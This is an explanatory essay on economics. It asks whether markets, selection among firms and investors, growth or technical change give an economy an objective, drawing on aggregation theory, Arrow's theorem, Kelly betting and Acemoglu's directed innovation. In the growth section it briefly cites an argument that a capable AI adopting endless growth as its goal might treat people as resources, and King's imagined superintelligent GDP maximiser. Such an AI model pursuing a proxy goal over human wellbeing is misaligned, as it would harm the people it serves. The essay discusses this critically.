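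When the conditions fail, people who each choose consistently can make inconsistent choices as a group. Suppose Dora and Eli each spend £24 a week on tea and cake. In the first week, tea costs £1 and cake costs £2. In the second, the prices are swapped.

| | Week 1: tea £1, cake £2 | Week 2: tea £2, cake £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 12 teas, 6 cakes | 11 teas, 2 cakes |
| Eli | 2 teas, 11 cakes | 6 teas, 12 cakes |
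| Total | 14 teas, 17 cakes | 17 teas, 14 cakes |

Dora's and Eli's choices are each consistent. Dora drinks a lot of tea, so she is poorer in the second week, when her first basket would cost £30. Eli is better off in the second week, and his second basket would have cost him £30 in the first. But suppose a single buyer with £48 made their combined purchases. In the first week this buyer chooses 14 teas and 17 cakes, although 17 teas and 14 cakes would have cost only £45. In the second week the buyer chooses 17 teas and 14 cakes, although 14 teas and 17 cakes would have cost only £45, so no utility function fits both choices.

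### Almost any total is possible

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s how little we can infer about total demand from the fact that individuals are rational. Their results concern excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. Kirman lists three properties that the total inherits from individuals:

1. It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices does not make it jump.
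2. The values of all the excess demands add up to zero, because people can spend only what they have.
3. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

No other property of individual consumers' excess demand carries over to the economy's total. Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, there is an economy of textbook consumers whose total excess demand is that function. His proof leaves out only prices below some level, which can be as small as we like.

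A function with these properties can be zero at many different sets of prices, each of which is an equilibrium. Some of these equilibria may be unstable, so that an economy that starts near one moves away and fails the recovery test. The groping rule, which raises the price of whatever is scarce, may never bring prices to an equilibrium. Adding firms does not help, and Kirman cites Timothy Kehoe's argument that it makes matters worse.

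Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that the result holds even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income, so it doesn't require an unusual mix of people. It is ruled out only if incomes are exactly equal as well, because everyone is then economically identical.

These results show what could happen, but real economies may be better behaved. Kirman describes work by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont which finds that differences between people can make total demand more regular. For example, total demand for coffee would collapse if everyone stopped buying it at the same price, but it declines smoothly if people stop at different prices. In one of Grandmont's examples, sufficiently varied preferences make the equilibrium unique and stable, and people don't even have to be rational as long as they stay within their budgets. In the limiting case, the whole population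 behaves like one textbook buyer who, Kirman says, does not meaningfully represent anyone in it. An economy can therefore look like an optimiser even when the people in it are not optimising.

Data on total spending support the same conclusion. Jerison reports that they rarely violate the consistency conditions that a single buyer would satisfy, although he describes these data as limited. He also explains why an exact representative consumer is unlikely when there are more than two goods. For a single consumer, after compensation for changes in purchasing power, the effect of the price of tea on purchases of cake equals the effect of the price of cake on purchases of tea, and the same must hold for every other pair of goods. Adding up different people generally destroys this symmetry, and even if a population has it, a slight change in tastes removes it. A population must have this symmetry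 to have a utility function, just as firms must have matching cross-effects to have a potential function.

An approximate fit may still be good enough for forecasting, but Kirman warns that it can fail when policy changes. If a new rule affects some people more than others, the representative who matched total demand before the rule may not match it afterwards.

### When the representative disagrees with everyone

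A representative consumer whose choices match total demand perfectly may still have preferences that reflect no one's interests. The representative may prefer situation A to situation B when every real consumer prefers B to A. Kirman illustrates this with a diagram of two people and credits Jerison with the first numerical example, from 1984. Jerison objects that the individual in Kirman's diagram matches total demand only in the two situations being compared, whereas a true representative has to match it at all prices and total incomes. He also plays down his own early example, because a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have made the representative agree with the real consumers.

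His 1997 paper gives an example with a much larger disagreement. Two people have equal incomes, and the price of one good doubles. Each would need 75% more income to be as well off as before, but the representative would need only about 12% more. If their incomes rose by 50%, both people would be worse off, while an economist who relied on the representative would report an improvement.

The gap arises from how the representative's compensation adds up as the price rises. For each extra penny on the price, the representative needs a penny for every unit the population is buying at that point. Jerison designed the two people's tastes so that they nearly give up the good if they become even slightly worse off. As the representative's income falls behind what the two people need, they buy less of the good, so the compensation grows even more slowly.

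Such tastes are unusual. Jerison (2006), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, a later version of the paper, says that disagreements this large require a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. The 1997 version shows that ordinary price changes cannot produce large gaps if income shares are fixed and everyone buys more of every good as they get richer. For a representative who always divides spending equally between two goods, doubling one price produces a gap of at most about 6%. Jerison also examined Robert Lucas's well-known calculation that a representative consumer would give up 42% of initial consumption to raise growth from 3% to 6% a year. In Jerison's examples of similar models, the representative and the real consumers differed by less than 3.4%, which he thought was close to the worst case.

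The possibility that a representative consumer contradicts a preference everyone shares is therefore a weak reason to distrust ordinary economic models. Jerison thinks there are better reasons: many populations have no representative consumer, and even one that never contradicts a shared preference gives more weight to richer people because they consume more.

The representative consumer's preferences do have a clear meaning if a planner redistributes income at every set of prices to maximise a chosen measure of social welfare. Total demand then matches that of a single buyer with the planner's preferences. But Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, proves that a population can have a representative consumer even when its income distribution is not optimal by any measure of social welfare. Orderly demand therefore does not show that the economy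 is serving a coherent idea of the common good.

### Voting does not supply the missing ranking

If markets don't provide a ranking of outcomes, perhaps politics could. Suppose a town has money for a hospital, a railway or a tax cut, and its voters fall into three equal groups:

- the first prefers the hospital, then the railway, then the tax cut
- the second prefers the railway, then the tax cut, then the hospital
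- the third prefers the tax cut, then the hospital, then the railway.

Two-thirds of the voters prefer the hospital to the railway, two-thirds prefer the railway to the tax cut, and two-thirds prefer the tax cut to the hospital. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although every voter has a consistent ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other voting rule fully avoids the problem. Suppose a rule turns any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society. Suppose also that it ranks one option above another whenever everybody does, and that its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rule that meets these conditions is one that always copies the same person's ranking.

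As Kirman mentions, Duncan Black showed that Arrow's theorem no longer holds if preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along a line, such as low to high public spending, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. A society that could compare how strongly people feel, perhaps by counting the noticeable steps that Argenziano and Gilboa propose, could add up utilities and get a consistent answer. A government might also adopt an objective without deriving it from everyone's preferences. But we cannot assume that a democracy has a consistent objective just because its citizens do.

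### Whether only individuals economise

Some economists think the search for the economy's objective rests on a confusion about language. Hayek (1968) suggested keeping the word "economy" for orders that serve specified ends, and calling the spontaneous order of the market a "catallaxy". In *Kinds of Order in Society*, he described a society as many people whose activities adjust to one another. Each person knows what to expect from the rest and can therefore pursue their own ends, without everyone having to share one.

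The economist James Buchanan went further in 1987, writing that "there is no social value scale, as such, established in market exchange", in a passage quoted by fellow economist Donald Boudreaux. Prices are a constraint that everyone faces, and each person adjusts to them while pursuing their own ends. On this view, only individuals economise, so it makes no sense to think of the economy as doing so. Boudreaux adds that households, firms and governments are organisations with goals, whereas an economy is the pattern of exchanges between them. Growth may result from those exchanges, but nobody trades in order to bring it about.

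Buchanan's claim that only individuals economise is a good objection to the view that the economy wants something. It agrees with the earlier finding that a market lacks the motivational states that List and Pettit require of an agent. But the economy could still act as if it had an objective. Pigou's drivers have no common scale of values, and each is only trying to get to work, yet together they reliably minimise the potential function Φ. The mathematics gives stronger evidence against an as-if objective, because cross-effects rarely match and total demand need not be consistent.

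The mathematics still allows a local direction of change, which is weaker than an objective function. As in the lamp economy, profit-seekers can follow current prices towards small changes that add to the money value of output. Jerison notes that a representative consumer's preferences work much like this over small changes. They resemble a test of whether the winners could compensate the losers, with more weight on the rich. Such a direction can exist at every point without an overall objective function, just as water in a whirlpool always flows somewhere but never reaches a lowest point.

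Dora and Eli's purchases show how this can happen. At the first week's prices, 14 teas and 17 cakes are worth £48 and the other total is worth £45. At the second week's prices, these values are reversed. If prices kept switching, each move from one total to the other would count as a £3 gain at the new prices. After two gains the pair would be back to their original purchases, so adding up years of such gains would not measure progress towards anything.

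A new process that makes more of every good from the same labour and materials is an improvement at any prices, because it raises the value of output. An economy's mix of products could therefore cycle while its productivity steadily rises. If nobody has to pay for the soot from a furnace, soot has no weight in the local direction, however much tastes and incomes change. So even an economy with no utility function can leave people with dirty air that most of them would reject.

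## What competition between firms and investors selects for

Selection can shape an industry even when nobody in it responds to prices or anything else. In the example of the superstitious bakers, all the remaining bakers covered their costs because those who didn't had closed. The economist Armen Alchian built a theory of the firm on this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950).

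He argued that maximising profit has no clear meaning for a firm that can't foresee the results of its actions, because each action has a spread of possible profits. One plan may offer a higher average profit and another a lower risk of ruin, and neither can be called the maximum. But a firm's survival depends on whether it actually makes a profit, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result.

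Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be, although none of the travellers can. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, the cars stranded there start up again and the traffic shifts, even though no driver has changed route. The survivors seem to have adapted to their surroundings, but they kept going only because they happened to be on a road with petrol.

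Luck can be mistaken for skill for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. If the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs are still playing after a thousand years. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence that its managers are skilled, unless we also know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

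Alchian made a weaker claim about this process than later writers did. He argued that a firm needs to make a profit to survive, but not the highest possible profit, and that it makes one by doing better than its actual rivals. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if nobody is running hard.

Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), used a similar process to defend the stronger assumption that firms maximise their expected returns. He compared a firm to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry. We trust that description because a player who couldn't get much the same results wouldn't be an expert. A business may set its prices by habit or at random, but it prospers and can expand if its choices happen to match those of a well-informed maximiser. Otherwise it loses resources and can carry on only with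 outside money. On this view, economists can treat firms as if they maximised returns, however managers actually decide.

Friedman regarded natural selection as only part of the case. He put more weight on the many applications in which the assumption had not failed, though he admitted that this evidence is "extremely hard to document". That is a serious weakness, because it makes the evidence hard to check.

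### What selection needs before it can optimise

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his 1964 dissertation. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that he built simple models of an industry under selection and found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

The argument that competition selects for profitable methods assumes that firms keep behaving in the same way. If a baker prices well by chance this year and switches to another arbitrary method next year, this year's profit goes to a business whose next price is no better than anyone else's. Improvements accumulate only if they persist within a firm or other firms can copy them, and a success that even its owner can't explain is hard to copy. The argument also assumes that profitable firms use their money to expand. If the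 owner of the best bakery in town doesn't want a second shop, most of the market is left to worse bakers. Finally, selection can only favour methods that some firm has already tried.

Winter and Richard Nelson later built a theory of economic change around such questions. In *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, Nelson and Winter (2002) describe firms as following skills and routines that learning and selection have shaped. They had already pointed out in their 1982 book that market conditions can change which decision rules are most profitable. Selection therefore fits an industry to past conditions, which may differ from future ones. For example, a bakery that buys a year's flour in advance does well while flour prices are rising and badly when they fall. After a decade of rising prices, most bakeries in a town would be buying in advance, and they would all do badly when prices fell.

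Competition can eliminate every firm that doesn't maximise profit without producing the stable, efficient economy that textbooks predict. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) modelled firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Under fairly general conditions, only profit maximisers survive. But as the successful firms expand, prices change, which changes how profitable each firm's methods are. If prices are sensitive enough to output, the economy can cycle forever or follow a chaotic path. In one example, it produces less than its technology and resources allow.

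A village of cider makers illustrates the problem. A gallon costs £1 to make. The owners live on a fifth of their revenue and put the rest into next year's cider, because they have nowhere else to invest. When the village makes Q gallons, each sells for £12,500/Q². In a year with 90 gallons, the price is £1.54 and the owners reinvest £111. The next year's 111 gallons sell for only £1.01 each, which leaves £90 to reinvest, so output returns to 90 gallons the following year. The village could make a steady 100 gallons and sell them at £1.25, but output never settles at that level. If a bad harvest cuts output to 95 gallons one year, output swings between 95 and 105 from then on, so the village also fails the recovery test. A bank that paid a decent rate of interest could end the swings, because the owners would then deposit some of the good year's money instead of putting it all into more cider.

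### How quickly better firms take over

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they would not if selection were quick and strict. The economist Chad Syverson found that in American manufacturing, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th.

Resources do move towards more productive businesses. Less productive plants are more likely to close, and in American retailing in the 1990s, nearly all the growth in output per worker came from new shops replacing old ones. The strength of the effect varies widely between countries. In 2009 Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated that factories in China could produce 30–50% more from the same inputs, and those in India 40–60% more, if capital and labour went to the more productive plants to the same extent as in the United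 States. Errors in the data probably inflate these figures, but are very unlikely to account for the whole gap.

Selection also favours profitable firms, which are not always the most efficient. In 2008 Syverson, with Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger, studied products such as concrete, ice and white bread, which are uniform enough to compare by physical quantity. A plant's survival depended heavily on demand for its product as well as on how much it made from its inputs, so an old plant with loyal customers can outlast a more efficient new one. New plants also tended to charge less than established ones, so measures based on revenue understated the new plants' efficiency.

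Research on organisations gives further reasons for doubt. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, reviews models in which a weak strategy that becomes established early is never displaced. It also describes William Barnett's finding that large organisations are less likely to fail even when they are weak competitors, because their size and standing protect them. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, a firm's luck carries over from one year to the next and is occasionally extreme, so the best results come mostly from luck, and over time selection can work against the most skilled firms.

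Firm selection therefore influences outcomes, but slowly and noisily. It favours firms that are more profitable than their existing rivals. Alchian's version fits this evidence much better than Friedman's.

### Betting with a favourable coin

Most firms can raise money from outside, so their survival also depends on the people who fund them. If every investor forecasts correctly, nobody funds a badly run firm, so it never opens and competition has no bad firms to eliminate. Blume and Easley point out that if investors disagree, a bad firm can last as long as the people who believe in it have money. Which firms survive then depends on which investors keep their money.

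Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone offers even money on every toss. A gambler stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads each round. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so in the long run the logarithm of her wealth grows each round by an average of

g = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

| Stake each round | Expected gain per round | Long-run growth per round (g) | £100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
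|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of wealth | 4% | +2.0% | £749 |
| 50% of wealth | 10% | −3.4% | £3 |

Staking half her money each round gives the gambler a higher expected return than staking a fifth, but almost certainly ruins her. If she stakes half, a win followed by a loss leaves her with 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of what she had. If she stakes a fifth, it leaves her with 1.2 × 0.8 = 96%, and she wins often enough to make up the loss. Her expected wealth after a hundred rounds of staking half is nearly £1.4 million, but only because she has a tiny chance of an enormous fortune.

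In 1956, John Kelly worked out how much of their wealth a bettor must stake each time for it to grow fastest. For an even-money bet, that share is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is 20% for a coin that wins 60% of the time. Anyone who regularly stakes more than about 39% of their wealth on this coin loses money in the long run, despite the favourable odds.

### Which investors come to own the market

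In a market, the odds depend on what other investors do. *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2007), explains which investors gain money when they trade with each other.

Two investors, Fay and Gus, have £100 each. Every day they can buy tickets that pay £1 if it rains the next day and tickets that pay £1 if it stays dry, and there are 200 of each. It rains on 60% of days. Fay knows this, and puts 60% of her money into rain tickets and 40% into dry ones. Gus thinks the chance of rain is 50% and splits his money equally. Together they spend £110 on rain tickets, so each of those tickets costs 55p. If it rains, Fay collects £109 and Gus £91. If it stays dry, she collects £89 and he £111.

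Whatever the price, rain multiplies the ratio of Fay's wealth to Gus's by 60/50, or 1.2, and a dry day multiplies it by 40/50, or 0.8. These are the same multipliers as for the gambler who stakes 20%, so Fay's wealth grows by about 2% a day relative to Gus's. After 100 days with the usual share of rain, she owns 88% of the money and a rain ticket costs 59p. Eventually she owns nearly all the money and the price settles close to 60p, which gives the right odds even though Gus never learnt anything.

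However, a more accurate investor can still lose ground by spending more. Suppose Fay spends 5% of her wealth each day and Gus spends 1% of his. Her better forecasts still gain her 2% a day on him, but her extra spending costs her about 4%, so her wealth relative to his falls by about 2% a day. Gus eventually holds almost all the wealth, and the rain ticket settles at the wrong price of 50p.

Blume and Easley's general result combines the two effects. It applies to complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event, and it assumes that the total amount of goods stays within bounds. Each investor has a survival index, and those with a lower index than someone else vanish. In the weather market, the index is

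ln β − D,

where β is the discount factor, the weight a person gives to tomorrow's consumption relative to today's, and D measures how wrong the person's beliefs are. D adds up, over rain and dry weather, the true probability times the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one. It is zero for Fay and 0.020 for Gus. If their spending reflects discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.030, so he survives.

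Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index. They mattered in the coin example because the gambler who stakes half sticks to a fixed rule, whereas these investors choose their savings and portfolios together to suit their own preferences. Gus is certain that, over an endless run of days, it will rain half the time. He thinks futures where it rains 60% of the time cannot happen, so he will sell Fay whatever he would own in them. One of those futures does happen, and he has nothing left in it, however bold or cautious he is.

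### Where the result fails

Real markets are far from complete. Nobody can buy insurance against most of what might happen to their career or their country. In incomplete markets, well-informed investors may lose to badly informed ones. If optimists bid up the price of a share until it offers a poor return, investors who see this may sensibly save less and spend more now, which leaves the optimists owning more and more of the market. According to Blume and Easley, however, Alvaro Sandroni found that investors still have an advantage in incomplete markets if they forecast correctly and have logarithmic utility, which leads them to bet as Kelly recommended.

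Emanuela Sciubba studied a market in which traders have to pay for information, and found that uninformed traders survive. Other work has shown that traders with mistaken beliefs can earn higher expected returns because they take more risk, but as the coin example shows, a high expected return does not guarantee survival.

The same point undermines Friedman's claim about firms. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms whose earnings are uncertain and whose owners decide how much to take out as dividends. A firm that maximises the expected present value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, because beyond that point the owners gain more from taking the money out. Given enough time, a run of losses will exhaust that reserve. Firms that hoard cash last longer, so in this setting selection does not favour the firms that maximise expected profit.

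### What the survivors want

None of these results depends on what the investors want the money for. If Fay loves opera, Gus loves football, and wealth moves from Fay to Gus, then Gus's preferences gain weight in the function that Negishi showed a competitive market maximises, and production shifts from opera houses to stadiums. Selection among investors therefore changes whose preferences count, but adds no goal of its own. Wealth drifts towards people who are patient and judge probabilities well. A malaria charity with an endowment and a billionaire who wants a private island do equally well if they are equally patient and judge probabilities equally well.

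This neutrality has a limit, because withdrawing money slows the growth of a fortune whatever the money is spent on. Someone who gives a tenth of her fortune to her neighbours each year loses ground as fast as someone who gambles a tenth away. Competition therefore favours investors whose values allow them to delay spending. A foundation that spends 5% of its endowment each year to relieve suffering now will shrink relative to a fund that spends nothing.

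In practice the drift is slow. Suppose two families earn the same return, but one spends 4% of its wealth a year and the other 3%. The second family's wealth takes about 67 years to double relative to the first's. In that time, taxes, divorces, wars and divisions among heirs can easily undo the change. Most households also live mainly on wages, which this process does not redistribute. Over centuries the effect could be much larger.

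### Growth as the goal

Since money moves towards those who reinvest it, growth itself might be the objective. Karl Marx gave the classic account in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). A weaver who sells cloth for £10 to buy a coat has finished once she has the coat. A merchant who buys cloth for £100 and sells it for £110 can use the £110 to start another round. Marx wrote the first sequence as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity) and the second as M–C–M′, where M′ is more money than M. The second sequence has no natural end. Marx called the capitalist "capital personified". A mill owner may have other interests, but if he stops reinvesting, he loses ground to those who keep reinvesting.

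This argument resembles the selection argument and has the same limits. It explains why a fortune that survives competition keeps growing, but it doesn't imply that total capital or total profit is as large as it could be. Marx expected the general rate of profit to fall as capitalists accumulated capital, which would be surprising if the system maximised that rate.

In essays from the 1990s onwards, including *Teleoplexy* (2014), Nick Land leaves out the capitalist and treats capitalism as a runaway feedback process in which commerce pays for technology and technology makes commerce more powerful. He thinks that capital is thereby becoming an intelligence with its own ends, to which human purposes are incidental. The feedback is real, but it doesn't show that capital has aims, since a forest fire also feeds on its own heat and has none. Particular companies and funds can pass List and Pettit's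 test for agency, but capital as a whole, like a market, has no evident preferences of its own to act on. Land can reply that he is describing something that has only begun. Present evidence would then not refute his claim, but it would also give little reason to accept it.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that grew up online in 2022 and became popular in Silicon Valley, welcomes the process. Some of its founders argue from physics that living things and civilisations tend to organise themselves to capture and use more energy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which firmly opposes the movement, lists some of the movement's main arguments, including that everything good comes from growth, that human wants are infinite, that free markets organise a technological society best, and that people should let intelligence and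 energy use drive each other upwards without limit. But even if nature did favour systems that use more energy, nobody would be obliged to help.

Nate Hagens, who worked in finance before he turned to ecology and energy, gives a similar description without the enthusiasm. In *Economics for the future* (2020), he compares the world economy to a superorganism, such as an ant colony, in which each member follows simple local rules. People and firms seek money, money buys goods, and making goods takes energy. He argues that the result is a mindless, energy-hungry structure that no government or company controls.

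O'Neill and colleagues argue that developers cannot expect to align AI with human wellbeing if they build it in an economy "where the goal is endless economic growth". A very capable system that adopted that goal might treat people as resources. They prefer post-growth economics, in which rich countries stop pursuing higher GDP and aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. Much of their paper concerns the harm that growth could do. They mostly assume that growth is the present economy's goal, and that claim needs separate evidence.

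In *Artificial Intelligence and the Utility Monster* (Resilience, 2018), the energy researcher Carey King asks how we could tell a world run by a superintelligent GDP maximiser from our own. He suggests some signs that we already live in such a world, including rising GDP, tax cuts for companies in place of spending on education, and falling life expectancy. He also cites the inclusion in GDP figures of activities such as prostitution, which statisticians had previously left out. If anything, this last sign is evidence against his suggestion, because counting an old activity for the first time raises the figure without producing anything. It shows at most that officials prefer a high GDP figure.

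### Growth against the record

King's question is a good one, because a GDP maximiser would do some things differently.

Energy use comes closest to supporting the growth claim. Between 1990 and 2019, world output more than doubled and world energy use rose by about two-thirds. Output and energy use usually rise together and slow together in recessions. But each unit of output took roughly a quarter less energy in 2019 than in 1990, which would not happen in a system that maximised energy use for its own sake. Firms have to pay for energy, so they look for ways to use less.

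Hagens and O'Neill's group can answer with the rebound effect. When an engine needs less fuel, running it becomes cheaper, so people run it more and spend what they save on other things that take energy to make. Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that rebound may cancel more than half of the energy savings that engineers expect from greater efficiency. This looks like a system returning partway to its old path after a disturbance, since some of the saving remains.

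Some countries have increased output while cutting emissions. From 1990 to 2019, British output grew by nearly 80% while greenhouse gas emissions within the country fell by more than 40%, and energy use fell too. This was partly because heavy industry moved abroad. Counting the emissions from making imported goods makes the fall in emissions smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

This offers little reassurance about the climate. Jefim Vogel, one of O'Neill's co-authors, and Jason Hickel found in 2023 that eleven rich countries had cut their carbon dioxide emissions, including those from imported goods, while their economies grew. At their 2013 to 2019 pace, these countries would need more than 200 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. Still, the British case suggests that carbon is like the soot from the seat factory. Emissions fell as cleaner power became cheaper and the law put a price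 on carbon, and economic activity did not push them back up.

Growth in rich countries has also slowed. Output per head in western Europe rose by about 4% a year between 1950 and 1973, but has risen by only about 1% a year since 2000. O'Neill and colleagues cite falling growth rates as one reason for rich countries to stop pursuing growth. The slowdown also counts somewhat against their claim that growth is the economy's goal, but it doesn't refute it. An optimiser can run out of easy improvements, and post-war Europe had a lot of catching up to do.

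In *Fully Grown* (2020), the economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes most of the slowdown in American economic growth to smaller families, which eventually mean fewer workers per person, and to a shift in spending from goods to services, where productivity rises more slowly. People chose both as they became richer. If he is right, households gave up much of the missing growth for things they preferred.

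The fall in working hours is the clearest example of the economy not maximising output. In 1870 a full-time worker in an industrial country worked close to 3,000 hours a year. The average is now about 1,800 in the United States and 1,350 in Germany, where output per hour is not far below the American level. If Germans worked American hours and were as productive in the extra time, Germany would produce about a third more. Taxes and part-time work explain some of the difference between the two countries, so it isn't a pure measure of what people want. People have also taken less of the gain from higher productivity as free time than John Maynard Keynes expected when he predicted in 1930 that a fifteen-hour week would be enough within a century.

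An economy that maximised output would have opened its borders to migration. In 2011 the economist Michael Clemens collected estimates that removing all barriers to migration would raise world output by 50% to 150%. The true figure may be much lower, since the estimates extrapolate far beyond anything countries have tried. Even a fraction of that gain would be larger than the gain from almost any other policy, but voters in rich countries mostly don't want open borders.

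### The version that survives

Growth passes a modest form of the recovery test. Output per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and it returned to its earlier path after the Depression of the 1930s. Governments and central banks help to restore growth because pension promises, public budgets and debts are all based on expected growth, and because voters punish governments for recessions. Many institutions aim at growth, but they also trade it off against other aims, and they sometimes fail to restore it. British output, for example, has never returned to its path from before the 2008 financial crisis.

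The defensible claim is that competition puts pressure on firms and investors without giving the economy as a whole a single goal. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make what people buy gains money to expand, and rivals that don't tend to shrink. An investor who spends heavily falls behind one who reinvests. These pressures keep pushing productivity up, unevenly and with many accidents, regardless of any damage that nobody has to pay for. They do not determine how much of the gain becomes output and how much becomes free time. Germans work about 450 fewer hours a year than Americans, although the pressure to cut costs is much the same in both countries.

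## What sets the direction of technology

Competition can only favour methods and products that somebody has already developed. Before a cheaper lamp can drive out a more expensive one, someone has to pay an engineer to work on lamps rather than kettles. The pressure to cut costs doesn't determine which project the engineer works on.

Economists study the direction of technology under the name "directed technical change". Their basic idea is that research goes where it is profitable. Research is more profitable if the product will have many buyers, if the developer can keep a large part of what those buyers spend, and if earlier discoveries have made the next step cheap. Inventors usually capture only a small share of what their inventions are worth to other people, so the most profitable project may not be the one that does the most good.

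In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) gathers evidence that researchers respond to these incentives. As the American baby boomers aged, drug companies shifted from developing drugs for the diseases of middle age to developing them for those of old age, and a 1% larger market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs. When the Union blockaded the South during the American Civil War, British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. Spinning patents then rose sharply, with no similar rise in weaving patents. The direction can also reverse. Green patents surged while American natural gas was expensive, then declined when shale gas made it cheap.

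Researchers sometimes favour products that have become scarce over those with a larger market. After dust storms ruined much of the soil of the American Midwest in the 1930s, agricultural innovation shifted towards the crops that had suffered most. Acemoglu's explanation is that when a product has no close substitute, scarcity raises its price so much that improving it becomes more profitable, even though less of it is produced.

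### When profit and benefit diverge

Acemoglu's model has two technologies and a fixed number of scientists, who work on whichever technology earns them more. Suppose the two technologies are cures and preventive treatments, and a course of either costs £10 to make. At the markups Acemoglu estimates for American health companies, the cure sells for £27 and the preventive treatment for £14.60. If buyers spend £1 million on each, the cure earns its maker about £630,000 after production costs, and the preventive treatment about £315,000.

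In the model, a technology's contribution to output depends on how much people spend on it, so cures and preventive treatments contribute equally in this case. But scientists earn twice as much from cures, so they move into cures until the added competition equalises the returns. By then, there are too many cures relative to preventive treatments.

To say how many too many, let R be the ratio of cures to preventive treatments that a planner would choose, divided by the ratio that the market produces. Acemoglu's result, slightly rearranged, is

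R = [(m₁ / m₂) × (1 − τ₂) / (1 − τ₁)]ᵏ, with k = σ / (1 − δσ).

Subscript 1 stands for prevention and 2 for cures. The profit share m is the fraction of sales revenue that is profit, and τ is the harm a technology does to outsiders as a fraction of what it adds to output. The exponent k depends on how easily one technology can substitute for the other (σ) and on how much past advances in a field make further advances in that field easier (δ, between 0 and 1).

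If two technologies have equal profit shares and do equal harm, R is 1 and the market divides scientists between them as the planner would. Two equally dirty technologies still pollute the air, but their pollution doesn't shift research towards either one. The market puts too much research into a technology if it has a higher markup than the alternative or does more unpriced harm. In the health example, m₁/m₂ is a half and k is about 1.2, so R is 0.43.

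| | Too much research goes into | Reason | R | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | cures, compared with prevention | higher markups | 0.43 | 5–6% of health consumption |
| Energy | fossil fuels, compared with clean power | climate damage in the United States | 0.44 | 2–3% of consumption |
| Manufacturing | automation, compared with tools for workers | workers' losses when they lose their jobs | 0.82 | about 1% of consumption |

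Acemoglu presents these rough estimates as suggestive. The energy figure also depends heavily on whose losses are counted. It is based on damage within the United States, about $26 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With worldwide damage of $185 per tonne, the planner would put almost no research into fossil fuels.

He leaves out several distortions that are harder to measure. For example, researchers may follow a fashion, or whole industries may stay with an inferior technology because nobody wants to switch alone.

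In the model, research passes the recovery test if δσ is less than 1. Scientists then move to whichever technology has fallen behind, and the old balance returns after a disturbance. If δσ is greater than 1, a lead grows until only one technology advances, and which one depends on where the economy started. Acemoglu's main estimates of δσ are about 0.1 for health, 0.4 for automation and 0.5 for cars. If these are right, history slows changes of direction in all three fields but doesn't prevent them.

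### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

Drug patents are a good example of how developers can fail to capture the returns on their work. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a compound, long before they can sell it. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two trials of prostate cancer treatments. One enrolled patients whose cancer had spread and took 3 years to complete. The other took 18 years to show that treatment extended patients' lives, because it enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, who live much longer. If each trial had started on the patent's filing date, a successful drug would have had 17 years of protection left in the first case and 2 in the second. A private firm paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

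To find out whether this was typical, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, which have a five-year survival rate of about 10%, and just over 6,000 for cancers that had not, which have a rate of about 70%. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, each 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate was associated with about 9% fewer trials.

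Early-stage cancers might have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities, rather than because of the delay before sale. The researchers tested this with leukaemias and other blood cancers, for which regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood count, as evidence that a drug works. Trials can then be short even if patients live for many years. Blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers had a general scientific advantage, they would have had more trials in this group too.

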